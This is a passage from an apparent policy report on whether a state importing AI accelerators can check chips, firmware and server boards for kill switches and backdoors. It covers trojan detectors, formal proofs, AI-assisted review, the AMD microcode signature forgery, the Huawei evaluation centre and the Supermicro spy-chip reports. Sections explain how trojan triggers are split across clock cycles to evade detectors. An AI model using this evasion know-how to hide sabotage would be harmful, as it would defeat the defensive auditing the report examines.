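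Rerunning the tools also takes a lot of computing power. Baker and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services estimate that work on a single modern design uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The state would also need the cell library and the foundry's process files, which are usually confidential. Xu and Pagliarini had a similar problem on a smaller scale. The academic cell library used for DANA lacks the files needed to generate a layout, so they switched to an open-source 7 nm kit.

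A better approach is to ask whether two versions of the circuit behave identically, wherever their cells happen to be. If *f* gives the outputs and next state of one version, and *g* those of the other, the inspector has to show that

*f*(*x*, *s*) = *g*(*x*, *s*) for every input *x* and every stored state *s*.

Chip designers routinely use software called equivalence checkers to confirm that a layout matches its hardware code. The inspector would still have to trust the checker, which is awkward for a state that suspects the United States, since the leading design-tool companies are American. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to hardware code among the open research problems that had received little or no work by early 2025.

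The seller could disclose only the parts that matter most for security, but Baker and colleagues note that an inspector would then have to confirm that a disclosed security processor really controls the chip and is not a decoy. Finding nothing wrong in the disclosed parts would also not rule out a kill switch elsewhere in the chip.

### Automated searches for suspicious logic

The fourth check, finding a backdoor in the code, is the hardest because nobody can read all of an accelerator's code with equal care. Researchers have written programs to pick out the logic most worth reading. An early method, Unused Circuit Identification, flagged any circuit that never affected an output during the designer's verification tests. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) describes how other researchers defeated it. They designed trojans so that at least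 one test affected the trojan's logic without meeting its trigger condition.

FANCI, published in 2013, does not depend on tests. It looks for inputs that almost never influence an output, because a trigger usually has many of these. For each input of a piece of logic, it estimates

control value = (cases in which changing the input changes the output) / (all cases).

If a trigger compares 64 bits with a secret value in one step, flipping one bit changes the result only when the other 63 already match. This is true for 2 of the 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, so each bit's control value is 2⁻⁶³, or about one in nine billion billion. FANCI flags signals with control values below a chosen threshold.

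VeriTrust, published in the same year, does use the verification tests. It assumes that situations the tests never produced cannot occur, then looks for inputs that would be redundant under that assumption. A simple trojan's trigger inputs would be redundant because the chip behaves normally until the trigger fires.

*Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) reports that FANCI produces many false alarms if its threshold is high and can miss trojans if it is low. VeriTrust produces fewer false alarms if the tests are thorough. An importing state would have to write those tests itself or rely on the untrusted designer's.

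More seriously, DeTrust showed in 2014 that an attacker could design trojans to pass both tools. The main way to evade FANCI is to spread the trigger over several clock cycles. In the 64-bit example, 16 small gates could each compare four bits and store the result in a flip-flop. Four gates would combine these results in groups of four in the next cycle, and a single gate would combine the last four in the cycle after that. Each gate then has only four inputs, each with a normal control value of 2/16, or one in eight, although the trigger as a whole still responds to only one value in 2⁶⁴.

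An attacker can get past VeriTrust by mixing the trigger with the chip's normal logic, so that the trigger's inputs also affect normal operation and no longer appear redundant.

Lowering the threshold for flagging a circuit as suspicious would not help much, because honest designers also split long comparisons into stages to make chips run faster. FANCI and VeriTrust could still catch a carelessly designed trojan. But an accelerator's designer is likely to know about DeTrust, so a clean result from either tool would be weak evidence that the design is safe.

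### Proving security properties

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design has a stated property for all possible inputs. If the property is false, the software usually produces a counterexample, a series of inputs that violates it. *Design for Assurance* (2023) describes a method that identifies logic that tests rarely exercise and then tries to prove security properties about the design. When a trojan makes a proof fail, the counterexample gives the inspector the inputs that trigger the trojan.

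The simplest formal check, bounded model checking, considers everything the design could do within a fixed number of clock cycles. Starting from reset, a check would have to cover 7 × 10¹⁶ cycles before the 56-bit counter fills. *A Golden-Free Formal Method* calls bounded model checking ineffective for detecting trojans. A stronger proof can start from any internal state, including one in which the counter is almost full. But it may also report states that the chip could never reach, and an engineer has to rule these out.

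*A Golden-Free Formal Method* offers a way around long triggers for what it calls non-interfering accelerators, whose results depend only on the current task and not on earlier ones. The idea is to compare two copies of the design that have different histories but receive the same input. In simplified form, the property is

output(*x*, *s*₁) = output(*x*, *s*₂) for every input *x* and all internal states *s*₁ and *s*₂.

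A trojan triggered by a series of events has to keep a record of them, so its behavior depends on its history and violates the property. The method guarantees detection however long the series is, and it doesn't require a clean chip for comparison.

This is a strong result, but a data-center GPU as a whole does not meet the condition. It stores programs and data between tasks, and its management processors are designed to react to earlier events. An inspector might apply the method to the GPU's arithmetic units, one at a time. The method would still miss a kill switch that stopped the clock from outside those units. It would also miss a trojan triggered by a single input value, because it needs no memory.

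The absence of any hidden function is hard to state as one property. To rule out a kill switch, an inspector would have to prove that the chip stops only for legitimate reasons, such as overheating, power loss or a reset command. That proof requires a list of legitimate reasons, and a designer who supplies the list could hide a kill switch under an entry such as "internal error". Ruling out exfiltration requires different properties, about which data may reach which outputs, and ruling out reduced performance requires others. Each proof excludes only one kind of misbehavior, as somebody defined it in advance.

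Baker and colleagues describe formal verification as labor-intensive and difficult to apply to complex hardware, but they expect AI to reduce the effort. An inspector could then check many more properties, though somebody would still have to decide which properties matter and which exceptions are innocent.

### AI tools for finding trojans

General-purpose language models can already read hardware code and point out trojans in it. *TrojanWhisper* (2024) tested several models on infected and clean designs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged every infected design and no clean ones (100% recall and precision).

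After the researchers altered the code, Gemini's scores stayed the same, but GPT-4o's recall fell to 85.7%. Meta's Llama 3.1 also had a recall of 85.7%, with a precision of 66.7%. The models found 82% to 98% of the trigger's lines of code, but only 32% to 46% of the payload's. A recall of 85.7% is six out of seven, which suggests a very small test set. If there were only seven infected designs, a model that found them all could still have a true miss rate of up to about 35%.

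*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that answers questions about hardware security and can run verification software on a design. The researchers demonstrated it on an S-box, a small component of AES encryption circuits. The S-box contained a trojan that waits for three particular bytes in a row and then leaks a secret key, one bit at a time, through a status light. A random three-byte sequence has a 1 in 2²⁴ chance of activating it, or about 1 in 17 million.

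VeriChat first checked the code for errors and found none. It then converted the code into gates and found seven flip-flops that an S-box should not need. Next, it wrote a test that sent the three trigger bytes, and the simulated circuit leaked the key. Finally, it tried to prove that the status light stays off after those bytes. It needed three attempts to state this property correctly, and the proof then failed, which confirmed the leak.

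The demonstration shows how much disclosure helps, since a tool that can read the code can find the trigger without guessing. But this trojan was easy to find. Some of its signals had names like "trojan_armed", which a real saboteur would avoid. Its seven extra flip-flops also stood out in an S-box, but an inspector has no independent figure for how many flip-flops an accelerator should contain. Antipov points out that the team that tested VeriChat had also planted the trojan, so the tool's ability to find unknown trojans is untested.

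VeriChat's headline score of 87.73% is the share of factual claims that a human expert found correct in its answers to 40 questions about hardware security. About one claim in eight was wrong. The score does not measure trojan detection. In another test, VeriChat rejected the false premise in 92% of 25 questions about invented technologies.

The test closest to an importing state's problem involved one of Nvidia's designs. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used AI agents to examine one module of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose hardware code Nvidia has published. The module receives requests to configure the accelerator and passes them on. The agents identified what needed protection, described a possible attack and wrote a test with 31 requests from a sender without special privileges. The module accepted all 31 and forwarded 30 to other parts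 of the accelerator, while the other went to an unused address.

This was a real finding about access control, but not a trojan. The module does not check what is making a request, perhaps because its designers expected the surrounding chip to do so. Hasan and colleagues say the danger depends on how a manufacturer builds the module into a larger system. A state that found the same missing check in an H100 would have to decide whether it was a backdoor, an oversight or a reasonable choice to leave the check to another part of the chip.

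Two other papers suggest that the field still has far to go. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) tries to locate trojans in a netlist produced from infected code, without a clean chip to compare against, which is closer to the position of a state that has only images. The survey *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes a detector that combines a language model's analysis of the code with simple classifiers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for identifying infected modules. But the survey found no language-model work dedicated to securing systems with several dies in one package, such as the H100.

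False alarms might be manageable even on a full accelerator. If its code had 10,000 modules and a tool wrongly flagged 1% of them, experts would have to read about 100. Missed trojans are a bigger worry, because a dishonest designer can test a trojan on the same tools and keep changing it until it passes. The survey describes a similar attack on software that detects stolen designs. A system called NetDeTox uses AI to rearrange a netlist and evades detection 90% of the time.

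None of these tests resembles searching a complete accelerator without knowing whether it contains a trojan. They also mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, so today's models would probably do better. In a more convincing test, one team with access to the detection tools would hide trojans in a large design, and another team would search for them without knowing how many there were.

### The seller's reasons to refuse

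Every method that starts from hardware code depends on the seller's consent, and a company like Nvidia has good reasons to withhold it. The code is among its most valuable secrets, and a foreign government might pass it to local competitors. Some blocks belong to other firms, whose licenses may forbid disclosure. US export controls cover technical information as well as finished chips, so a company might need its government's permission to share a design with China. A reviewer might also find an accidental flaw and keep it secret to attack other owners of the same chip.

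Baker and colleagues think disclosure may harm sellers less than it first appears, because a seller would gain customers' confidence and thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the design information for leading AI chips. The second argument is only partly convincing. A proper review would need complete and current files, whereas a stolen copy may be incomplete or outdated and may have reached only one rival.

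Confidential review could let a state check a chip design while learning little about it. The seller would load the design onto a secure computer, the state's software would examine it there, and only a short answer would come out. A less detailed answer would reveal less about the design. But a bare "no backdoor found" would be hard to act on, and if the software flagged a circuit, the state's engineers would want to see it.

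An AI reviewer could follow up on its own findings, which a fixed program cannot do. Baker and colleagues note that its memory could also be erased afterward, unlike a human inspector's. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complex properties without revealing secrets, if the technology develops favorably. Their suggestion concerns AI agreements, but it would apply equally well to chip designs.

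Both sides would have to trust the reviewer and the computer it runs on. Baker and colleagues note that confidentiality technology is only as secure as the hardware it runs on, which the inspector must have other reasons to trust. A state could hardly rely on a review of Nvidia's design that ran on Nvidia's chips. If the state used its own chips, Nvidia would have to worry that they were copying the design.

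## Auditing the firmware

A chip whose circuits contain nothing malicious can still have a kill switch, because its control processors run firmware that can stop it. Firmware is easier to inspect than silicon in one respect, because it is a file that people can copy, search and read without destroying a chip. But the seller can replace the file after the inspector has finished.

### Why firmware suits a kill switch

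To put a kill switch in a chip's circuits, someone has to change the design before the factory makes the chip. A kill switch in firmware, such as a date after which the chip won't start, can take a few lines of code. The seller could send firmware containing the kill switch to a single customer and later replace it with a clean version, leaving nothing for an inspector to find.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that building AI rules into computing equipment may not require new hardware, since firmware or driver updates that use chips' existing features might be enough. The paper deals with openly agreed controls, such as offline licensing, but a seller could add a hidden control the same way.

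Nvidia has used firmware to make one of its products perform worse at a particular task. In February 2021, it announced that the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, so that miners would leave the cards to other buyers. The limit relied on a check between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip. A month later, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it. The case shows that Nvidia can selectively restrict one kind of calculation and that a single software release can lift the restriction. It is not evidence of a hidden function in an H100, because the limit was public and applied to a consumer card.

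### What runs on an Nvidia GPU

When a GPU powers on, its boot ROM loads the next piece of firmware and checks its digital signature before running it. That firmware checks the piece after it, and so on up to the GPU System Processor. This process is called secure boot. Nvidia creates each signature with a private key, and the chip verifies it with the matching public key, so only Nvidia can produce firmware that the chip will accept. Anyone can still read a firmware file if it isn't encrypted.

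An auditor would find the code in several forms. A binary is a program in machine code, without the text that its programmers wrote.

| Part | What an owner can get | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | No file | In the silicon |
| Firmware for the security processors | Signed binaries, which may be encrypted | In flash memory on the board, or in the driver package |
| Firmware for the GPU System Processor | Signed binary | In the driver package |
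| Part of the driver in the operating system's kernel | Source code | On the host computer |
| Libraries that AI programs call | Binaries, mostly | On the host computer |

The published source code of the driver's kernel part is of limited use to an auditor because Nvidia has moved much of the driver's work to the GPU System Processor. Nvidia releases that processor's firmware only as a binary of tens of megabytes.

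Encryption is a bigger obstacle. Nvidia encrypted one stage of a security processor's code in the Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch, with a key derived from a secret in the hardware. Comments in the Linux driver for some older Nvidia GPUs describe a "heavy secure" mode, in which the host computer cannot read a control processor's memory or registers. Only Nvidia-signed code can enter this mode. To read encrypted firmware, an auditor needs Nvidia's help or a flaw that exposes the key.

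### The steps of an audit

A full audit has five steps:

1. Obtain the source code, or the binary if the seller will not disclose the source.
2. Analyze it for hidden functions.
3. Compile the source code into a binary.
4. Confirm that this binary matches the one the seller ships.
5. Confirm that the chip runs it.

Source code is much easier to read than a compiled binary, because compiling removes most of the names, comments and structure. If the auditor has only the binary, software can turn it back into instructions and produce an approximation of the original program, but people then have to work out what each part is for. In either form, a backdoor could look like an ordinary memory error, which an auditor would probably report as a bug.

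The source code also has to be complete. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. The attacker had hidden the backdoor in test files and included the script that activated it only in the release packages, so someone reading the public source repository would not have seen the script.

Two builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them, which makes it harder to check firmware by compiling its source and comparing the result. Compilers may record the time or the name of a folder, and different versions of a compiler produce different instructions. Engineers can remove these differences to make a build reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and settings always give the same file, bit for bit. The comparison has to leave out Nvidia's signature, because the auditor cannot reproduce it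 without the private key.

Even when the firmware matches almost perfectly, the seller has to explain every remaining difference and the auditor has to verify each explanation, because changing a single bit could reverse a security check. In RISC-V, the instruction set used by Nvidia's newer control processors, "branch if less than" and "branch if greater than or equal to" differ by one bit.

Even a perfect match is reliable evidence only if the compiler can be trusted. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, and into new copies of itself, while the source code of both looks clean. If the auditor used a compiler from the seller, both binaries could contain the same backdoor and still match.

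### Confirming what the chip runs

Secure boot verifies only that Nvidia signed the firmware, so it does not complete the audit. The chip would also boot a different file from the one the auditor approved, as long as that file had a valid signature.

Attestation is more specific. The chip calculates a hash *H* of its firmware, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes. It then signs the hash together with a random number *n* that the verifier has just sent:

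report = Sign_*k*(*H*(firmware), *n*).

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report, and the key *k* never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected value. This check is useful to a company that rents GPUs and trusts Nvidia but not the cloud provider. It is circular for a state that distrusts Nvidia, because Nvidia designed the hardware that holds the key and the code that calculates the hash, and could have designed the chip to run one file and send the hash of another.

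An inspector can avoid relying on some of this self-reporting by reading the board's flash memory with laboratory equipment and recording the firmware that the host sends to the GPU at start-up. These methods show which files went into the chip, but not whether code already in the silicon alters those files or runs alongside them.

Baker and colleagues conclude that verification based on a chip's own security features faces severe challenges, including untrusted suppliers, and that insecure chips may need replacing. They call for thoroughly vetted, open-source hardware designs for secure boot, which chipmakers would have to adopt. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia took a step in this direction in 2022 when they announced Caliptra, an open-source design for a block that measures and attests firmware. As with any disclosed security processor, a state would still have to confirm that the block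 matched its design and actually controlled the chip.

Boot ROM is the hardest part of the firmware to check by reading files, because the inspector has no file for it. But it is usually small and stores each bit as a physical difference in the circuit, so an inspector with a delayered chip may be able to read it from microscope images. The inspector would have to find the memory and work out the order of the bits. Chips made from the same masks contain the same boot ROM, so one successful reading could cover a whole product.

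Nvidia, like Apple, has sold chips with a boot ROM flaw that it cannot repair. In 2018, researchers found that the Tegra X1's boot ROM did not properly limit the length of one type of USB request. Anyone with physical access could use this to run their own code before the signature checks. The flaw also let outsiders study code that the chip normally hides.

### AMD's broken signature check

In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed a similar weakness in processors from AMD, another American chip company. AMD signs updates to its microcode, a layer of firmware that controls how a processor carries out some of its instructions, and the processor is supposed to reject any update AMD hasn't signed. The researchers found a way to forge the signature for every processor generation from Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD later said Zen 5 was also affected.

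An AMD update includes the public key for checking its signature. To make sure that the key is AMD's own, the processor calculates a short value from it and compares this with a value stored in the chip. The calculation used AES-CMAC, which processes data in 128-bit blocks:

*c*ᵢ = AES_*k*(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *m*ᵢ),

where *m*ᵢ is the current block, *c*ᵢ₋₁ the previous result, *k* a secret key, and ⊕ outputs a one wherever two bits differ. (The last block gets a small extra adjustment.) AES-CMAC is secure only while *k* stays secret. Anyone who knows *k* can run each step backward, choose all the blocks but one, and calculate the remaining block so that the final value matches AMD's.

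The researchers recovered the key *k* from an old Zen 1 processor and recognized it as an example key printed in a US government standard. AMD had used the same key in later generations. They could therefore generate public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's until they found one whose private key they could work out, then use that private key to sign their own microcode. As a demonstration, they changed the instruction that supplies random numbers so that it always returned 4. An attacker could use a change like this to weaken encryption.

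The attack requires administrator access to the computer, and the altered microcode disappears when the power goes off. But it undermined AMD's protection for confidential cloud computing, which is meant to hold even against an administrator. In March 2025, the researchers released tools for examining and writing AMD microcode. The flaw let both attackers and auditors get past AMD's signature check, and AMD's repair locked both out again.

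Nothing in the flaw itself points to sabotage, but a state that already distrusted AMD would have had difficulty ruling it out.

### The Huawei center

The best-documented precedent for auditing a foreign supplier's code is Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC). It opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British telephone and internet networks. Huawei owned the center, but staff there needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

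The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes how a board set up in 2014 supervised this unusual arrangement. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from Huawei, the center, the government and network operators. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year that the center could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

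The center was small. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), six people resigned in 2019, and staffing fell as low as 34 before ending the year at 39. New recruits worked under escort for about six months while they waited for clearance. The center completed 42 product evaluations that year, about one per staff member, and also studied complete networks and checked Huawei's repairs. It aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. Its analysts relied on software tools because Huawei's products were too large and complex to examine otherwise.

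#### Matching the source to the product

The center's analysts had Huawei's source code but could not at first show that it was the code running in British networks. They tried to match the two in 2011 and failed. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only the code for features that British operators had bought, so the center could not rebuild the full product.

In December 2016, Huawei promised to supply the full code and the software needed to compile it. The full code seems to have arrived from 2017 onward. By the 2018 report, the NCSC wanted a repeatable build for every product used in Britain. According to a passage quoted by Commsrisk, a telecoms news site, this would let the center routinely compare its own binary with the installed one. The center had matched one product by the end of 2018 and eight builds by the end of 2019, more than eight years after its first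 attempt.

Even then, the NCSC doubted the success would last, because each match came from a special project for Britain, not from Huawei's normal development process. In 2020, Huawei again supplied eight builds that met the standard, and it promised the same for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from that December.

In 2019, Britain's four operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and the center had to analyze each one, which added to its work. Huawei described them as part of a single worldwide product line, but the center had no evidence of this and could not rely on inspections in other countries. A state that audits Nvidia's firmware should therefore try to limit the number of versions its data centers use.

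#### What the center found

The center found many serious flaws, including weak cryptography, default passwords and memory errors in code that anyone on the network could reach. Some developers had redefined safe programming functions as unsafe ones. The NCSC suspected that developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

In the most serious case in 2019, the center found critical vulnerabilities in fixed-line network equipment, in code that handled messages from users, and operators had to take emergency measures. Huawei repaired the vulnerabilities within the agreed time but also added a command that switched off the product's additional layers of protection. The NCSC took this as evidence of poor security awareness.

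The NCSC did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The board's reports for 2020 and 2021 did not mention finding a deliberate backdoor, and neither had a confidential annex, so the board was probably not withholding such a finding in a secret section. This is moderately good evidence about the code the center examined, but weaker evidence about intent, because someone could have planted some of the many flaws the center found.

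#### The assurance the board could give

The board's confidence fell as the center learned more. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that the center had met its duty to provide assurance that risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The board's 2018 report offered "only limited assurance" about the long term. According to the journalists Li and Soo, the 2019 report repeated this judgment and described further significant problems in Huawei's engineering.

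The 2020 report again gave only "limited" assurance, which depended on the center's detailed knowledge of the defects. Reported vulnerabilities had risen sharply, but the NCSC attributed the rise to better analysis and some especially bad components, not to a decline in Huawei's products. The 2021 report found no overall improvement in quality. The board hoped that a new telecommunications law would allow it to give more assurance.

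The audit was still useful because British officials understood the defects well enough to tell Huawei what to repair and tell operators how to protect themselves. In at least one case in 2019, the center delayed sending Huawei the full details of a vulnerability so that Britain could deal with it first. The delay was sensible for Britain, but it gives sellers a reason to fear that a reviewing government will withhold flaws it finds.

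The center also depended on politics and on the seller's cooperation. In 2020, Huawei was late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the center requested. The American sanctions imposed on Huawei from May 2019 also applied to the center, because Huawei owned it, and delayed some of the center's tools. When Huawei began to replace American components, the center expected to need much more hardware analysis to reach the same level of confidence. In July 2020, the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. The NCSC had advised operators to stop buying certain products because the latest sanctions would make those products harder to assess.

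Few importing states could get similar terms from Nvidia, because it can sell its chips elsewhere and US export controls might prevent it from sharing its source code. Britain's supplier was eager to keep its market and willing to hand over source code, but matching that code to a handful of products still took years. An accelerator's firmware may be smaller than the software of a national telephone network, which would make it easier to audit.

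### Updates after inspection

An audit applies to one exact file. A new version has a different hash and may behave differently, so the earlier audit doesn't cover it. If there are few changes, an auditor can save time by comparing the versions and reading only what changed. Huawei often sent patches that altered a large part of a product, so the center had to redo much of its work.

If an audit takes six months and the seller releases an update every three, the owner must choose between code that is at least six months old and code that nobody has checked. The host computer supplies the GPU System Processor's firmware at start-up, so a data center can keep using the approved file. But the owner can't always return to an older version, because many chips permanently record the lowest version they may run to stop attackers from reinstalling a flawed one.

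Refusing updates leaves known flaws open. AMD fixed the forged-signature flaw with a firmware update, so an owner who distrusted the update and rejected it would have kept a processor that accepted microcode with forged signatures. AI has made refusing updates riskier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that the AI company Anthropic and its partners, including Nvidia, found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software using an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview. Attackers with similar tools can search old firmware for flaws, or compare it with a published update to see what the update fixed.

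Old code also becomes harder to maintain. Huawei's products in Britain relied on an outdated third-party operating system that lost mainstream support in 2020. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% still to be updated or replaced. Many of the boards were spread across the country and needed a visit from an engineer.

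An AI data center that refuses updates may also lose speed improvements and support for new software. The seller can make some software a condition of sale, as Nvidia has done with Fleet Intelligence for certain overseas cloud companies. A state could accept urgent security fixes after a quick review and postpone everything else, but those fixes are the updates a dishonest seller could most easily get past an auditor.

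### What AI changes

AI could make it practical to repeat an audit for every update. The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its AI model, Claude, to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

The researchers began with fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether any makes it fail. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs, so they turned each test into a mathematical statement about every input up to a certain size, and Claude wrote the proof. A small program in the proof system Rocq then checked each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

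The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test sends data into a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzz tests had missed.

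The proofs suit a firmware audit because they cover compiled programs for RISC-V, the instruction set of Nvidia's newer control processors. They also apply directly to the binary, so an auditor would not have to trust the compiler or match the binary to its source. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the same reason for working on binaries. Leip's team proved how a complete Linux program behaves from start to finish on x86, the instruction set of most servers. If this approach extends to firmware, a state could skip matching the binary to its source, which took the Huawei center eight years.

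The size of firmware is one obstacle. At four bytes per instruction, ten megabytes of firmware code would contain 2.5 million instructions, about 140 times as many as OpenNET's example. At the same ratio of proof lines to instructions, the proof would be 83 million lines long. Claude has already written more than that in total, but one large program with many connected parts is likely to be harder to verify than hundreds of small ones.

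The computing environment also makes GPU firmware harder to verify. Anthropic's proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time with a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a mathematical model of how Linux responds. GPU firmware has to react to interruptions, share work with other processors and control hardware through registers that Nvidia has only partly documented. An auditor would need an accurate model of that hardware, and probably Nvidia's help to write it.

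Proving that a program never crashes does not prove that it has no kill switch. Firmware that checks the date and shuts the chip down in an orderly way would pass, because it exits normally. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. For firmware, as for circuits, someone would have to list every legitimate reason for the chip to stop.

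A proof about a program also doesn't cover the software and hardware that the program depends on. The blog kirancodes.me describes a compression library with a computer-checked proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. Over a weekend, an AI agent attacked the library with 105 million test runs and found a memory flaw outside the proof's scope, in the runtime, the supporting software that the library needs to run. A GPU's firmware similarly depends on the boot ROM and the circuits, and a kill switch in either would work even if the firmware had no flaws.

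A seller could also use AI to prove that each update has an agreed property, such as stopping the chip only under a short list of conditions. Computer scientists proposed sending programs with such proofs, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. Nvidia would send the binary and its proof, and the state would check the proof on its own computers, which is far easier than finding a proof. Nvidia could keep its source code secret, but it would have to give the state a decrypted copy of any firmware the proof covered.

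## Circuit boards and the Supermicro reports

An attacker who cannot alter a chip or its firmware could add a part to the circuit board instead. Boards are much easier to tamper with than dies, but they are also easier to inspect, because an inspector can see the parts and examine them without destroying anything. The best-known allegation of such tampering concerns Supermicro, a Californian company that makes servers and motherboards. Bloomberg reported in 2018 and again in 2021 that Chinese agents had tampered with its products.

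### Tampering with a board and inspecting one

An attacker needs access to a chip factory or the design files to change a die, but a skilled technician can change a finished board with soldering equipment. In *Modchips of the State*, a conference talk on whether Bloomberg's first story was technically possible, the security researcher Trammell Hudson explains that most boards use standard components with public datasheets. Supermicro also leaves many spare places for parts on its boards so one board can serve several models.

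The size of the parts helps the inspector. One common type of small resistor covers about 1.2 square millimeters, some 120,000 times the area of a thousand-transistor trojan in an H100. Hudson describes several checks that factories and buyers can make:

| Check | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Optical scan of each bare layer against the design file | Extra holes or wires | Anything already in the design file |
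| Electrical test of the bare board | A buried part that changes the connections | A buried part, if someone has altered the test to ignore it |
| Visual check of the finished board | An added or missing part | A different chip with the same markings |
| X-ray | A part between layers, or a chip posing as a resistor | A counterfeit chip that looks similar inside |
| Reading the flash memory | Altered firmware | A part that alters the data after it leaves the memory |

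Only someone in the factory can do the first two checks, because a buyer receives the finished board. The buyer also needs a reference design to compare the board against. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares server designs, publishes circuit diagrams, parts lists and layer drawings that owners can use for this, but Supermicro treats its own designs as trade secrets.

Without such files, harmless oddities are hard to explain. Sophia D'Antoine of River Loop Security took apart a Supermicro board and found a component sitting on a test point and printed labels that did not match the parts. An X-ray showed that the component was an ordinary inductor, a coil of wire.

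### The management controller

The baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to control a server remotely, is probably the most valuable target on the board. It has its own network port or shares the server's. According to Hudson, it can switch the main processor on and off and present a fake USB drive to the server. On many servers, it can also read and write the main memory and replace the firmware that starts the machine. Someone who controls the BMC therefore has a kill switch for the server and a backdoor into it.

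An attacker may not need to add a chip to get this control. In August 2026, HD Moore of the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen flaws in BMCs from manufacturers including Supermicro, Dell and Huawei. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that Moore found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, and that 54% of them (about 46,000) had at least one of these flaws. A second scan of more than 120,000 BMCs inside corporate networks found a critical vulnerability in 29%. Many of the new flaws require an attacker to log in first, but some don't. A state with limited money should check its BMCs' firmware and network connections before X-raying boards.

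### Bloomberg's 2018 report

On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards during manufacture in China. According to the summary in *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018), security testers found the chips in 2015 while examining servers made by Elemental, a video-compression company that Amazon was about to buy. The chips reportedly looked like signal conditioning couplers, a common small component, and could alter a server's operating system and let spies control the machine remotely. Bloomberg also reported that Apple found similar chips in 2015.

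According to passages Hudson quotes, the chips were also connected to the BMC, and the operation affected almost 30 companies. One person who had seen pictures told Bloomberg that some chips were thin enough to fit between the layers of a board.

Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources, including six current and former national security officials, two people inside Amazon's cloud business and three at Apple. It said its reporters had spent more than a year on the story and conducted over 100 interviews (Fleishman 2018, *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story*).

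Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security expert named in the article, had told the reporters how such an implant could work in theory. He later said the scenario they described "didn't make sense". It also resembled his hypothetical example so closely that it seemed to come from his conversations with them.

### The denials and the audit

All three companies denied the story in detail. Apple (2018) said that it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was not under a gag order. It suggested that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory and concluded that the infection was accidental.

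AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* says that Amazon commissioned a single outside security review before buying Elemental, and that the reviewers reported no modified hardware. Supermicro's *CEO letter* (2018) pointed out that nobody had shown the company an affected board, and that proving something did not happen is difficult.

These companies had commercial reasons to deny the story, but they could have done so in vaguer terms. Publicly traded companies would risk serious legal penalties by lying so specifically, so the denials are moderately strong evidence against it.

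British and American officials supported Apple's and Amazon's denials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had "no reason to doubt" the companies' assessments, according to Lincoln Daily News' *UK cyber security agency backs Apple, Amazon China hack denials*. The US Department of Homeland Security used almost the same words. These statements show that the agencies trusted the companies, but not that they examined any boards.

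CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is ‘very real’* reports that Kirstjen Nielsen, the homeland security secretary, told a Senate hearing the following week that her department had no evidence supporting the article. The same day, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency (NSA) said that government investigators had so far found nothing to support it. FBI director Christopher Wray told senators to "be careful what you read", but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

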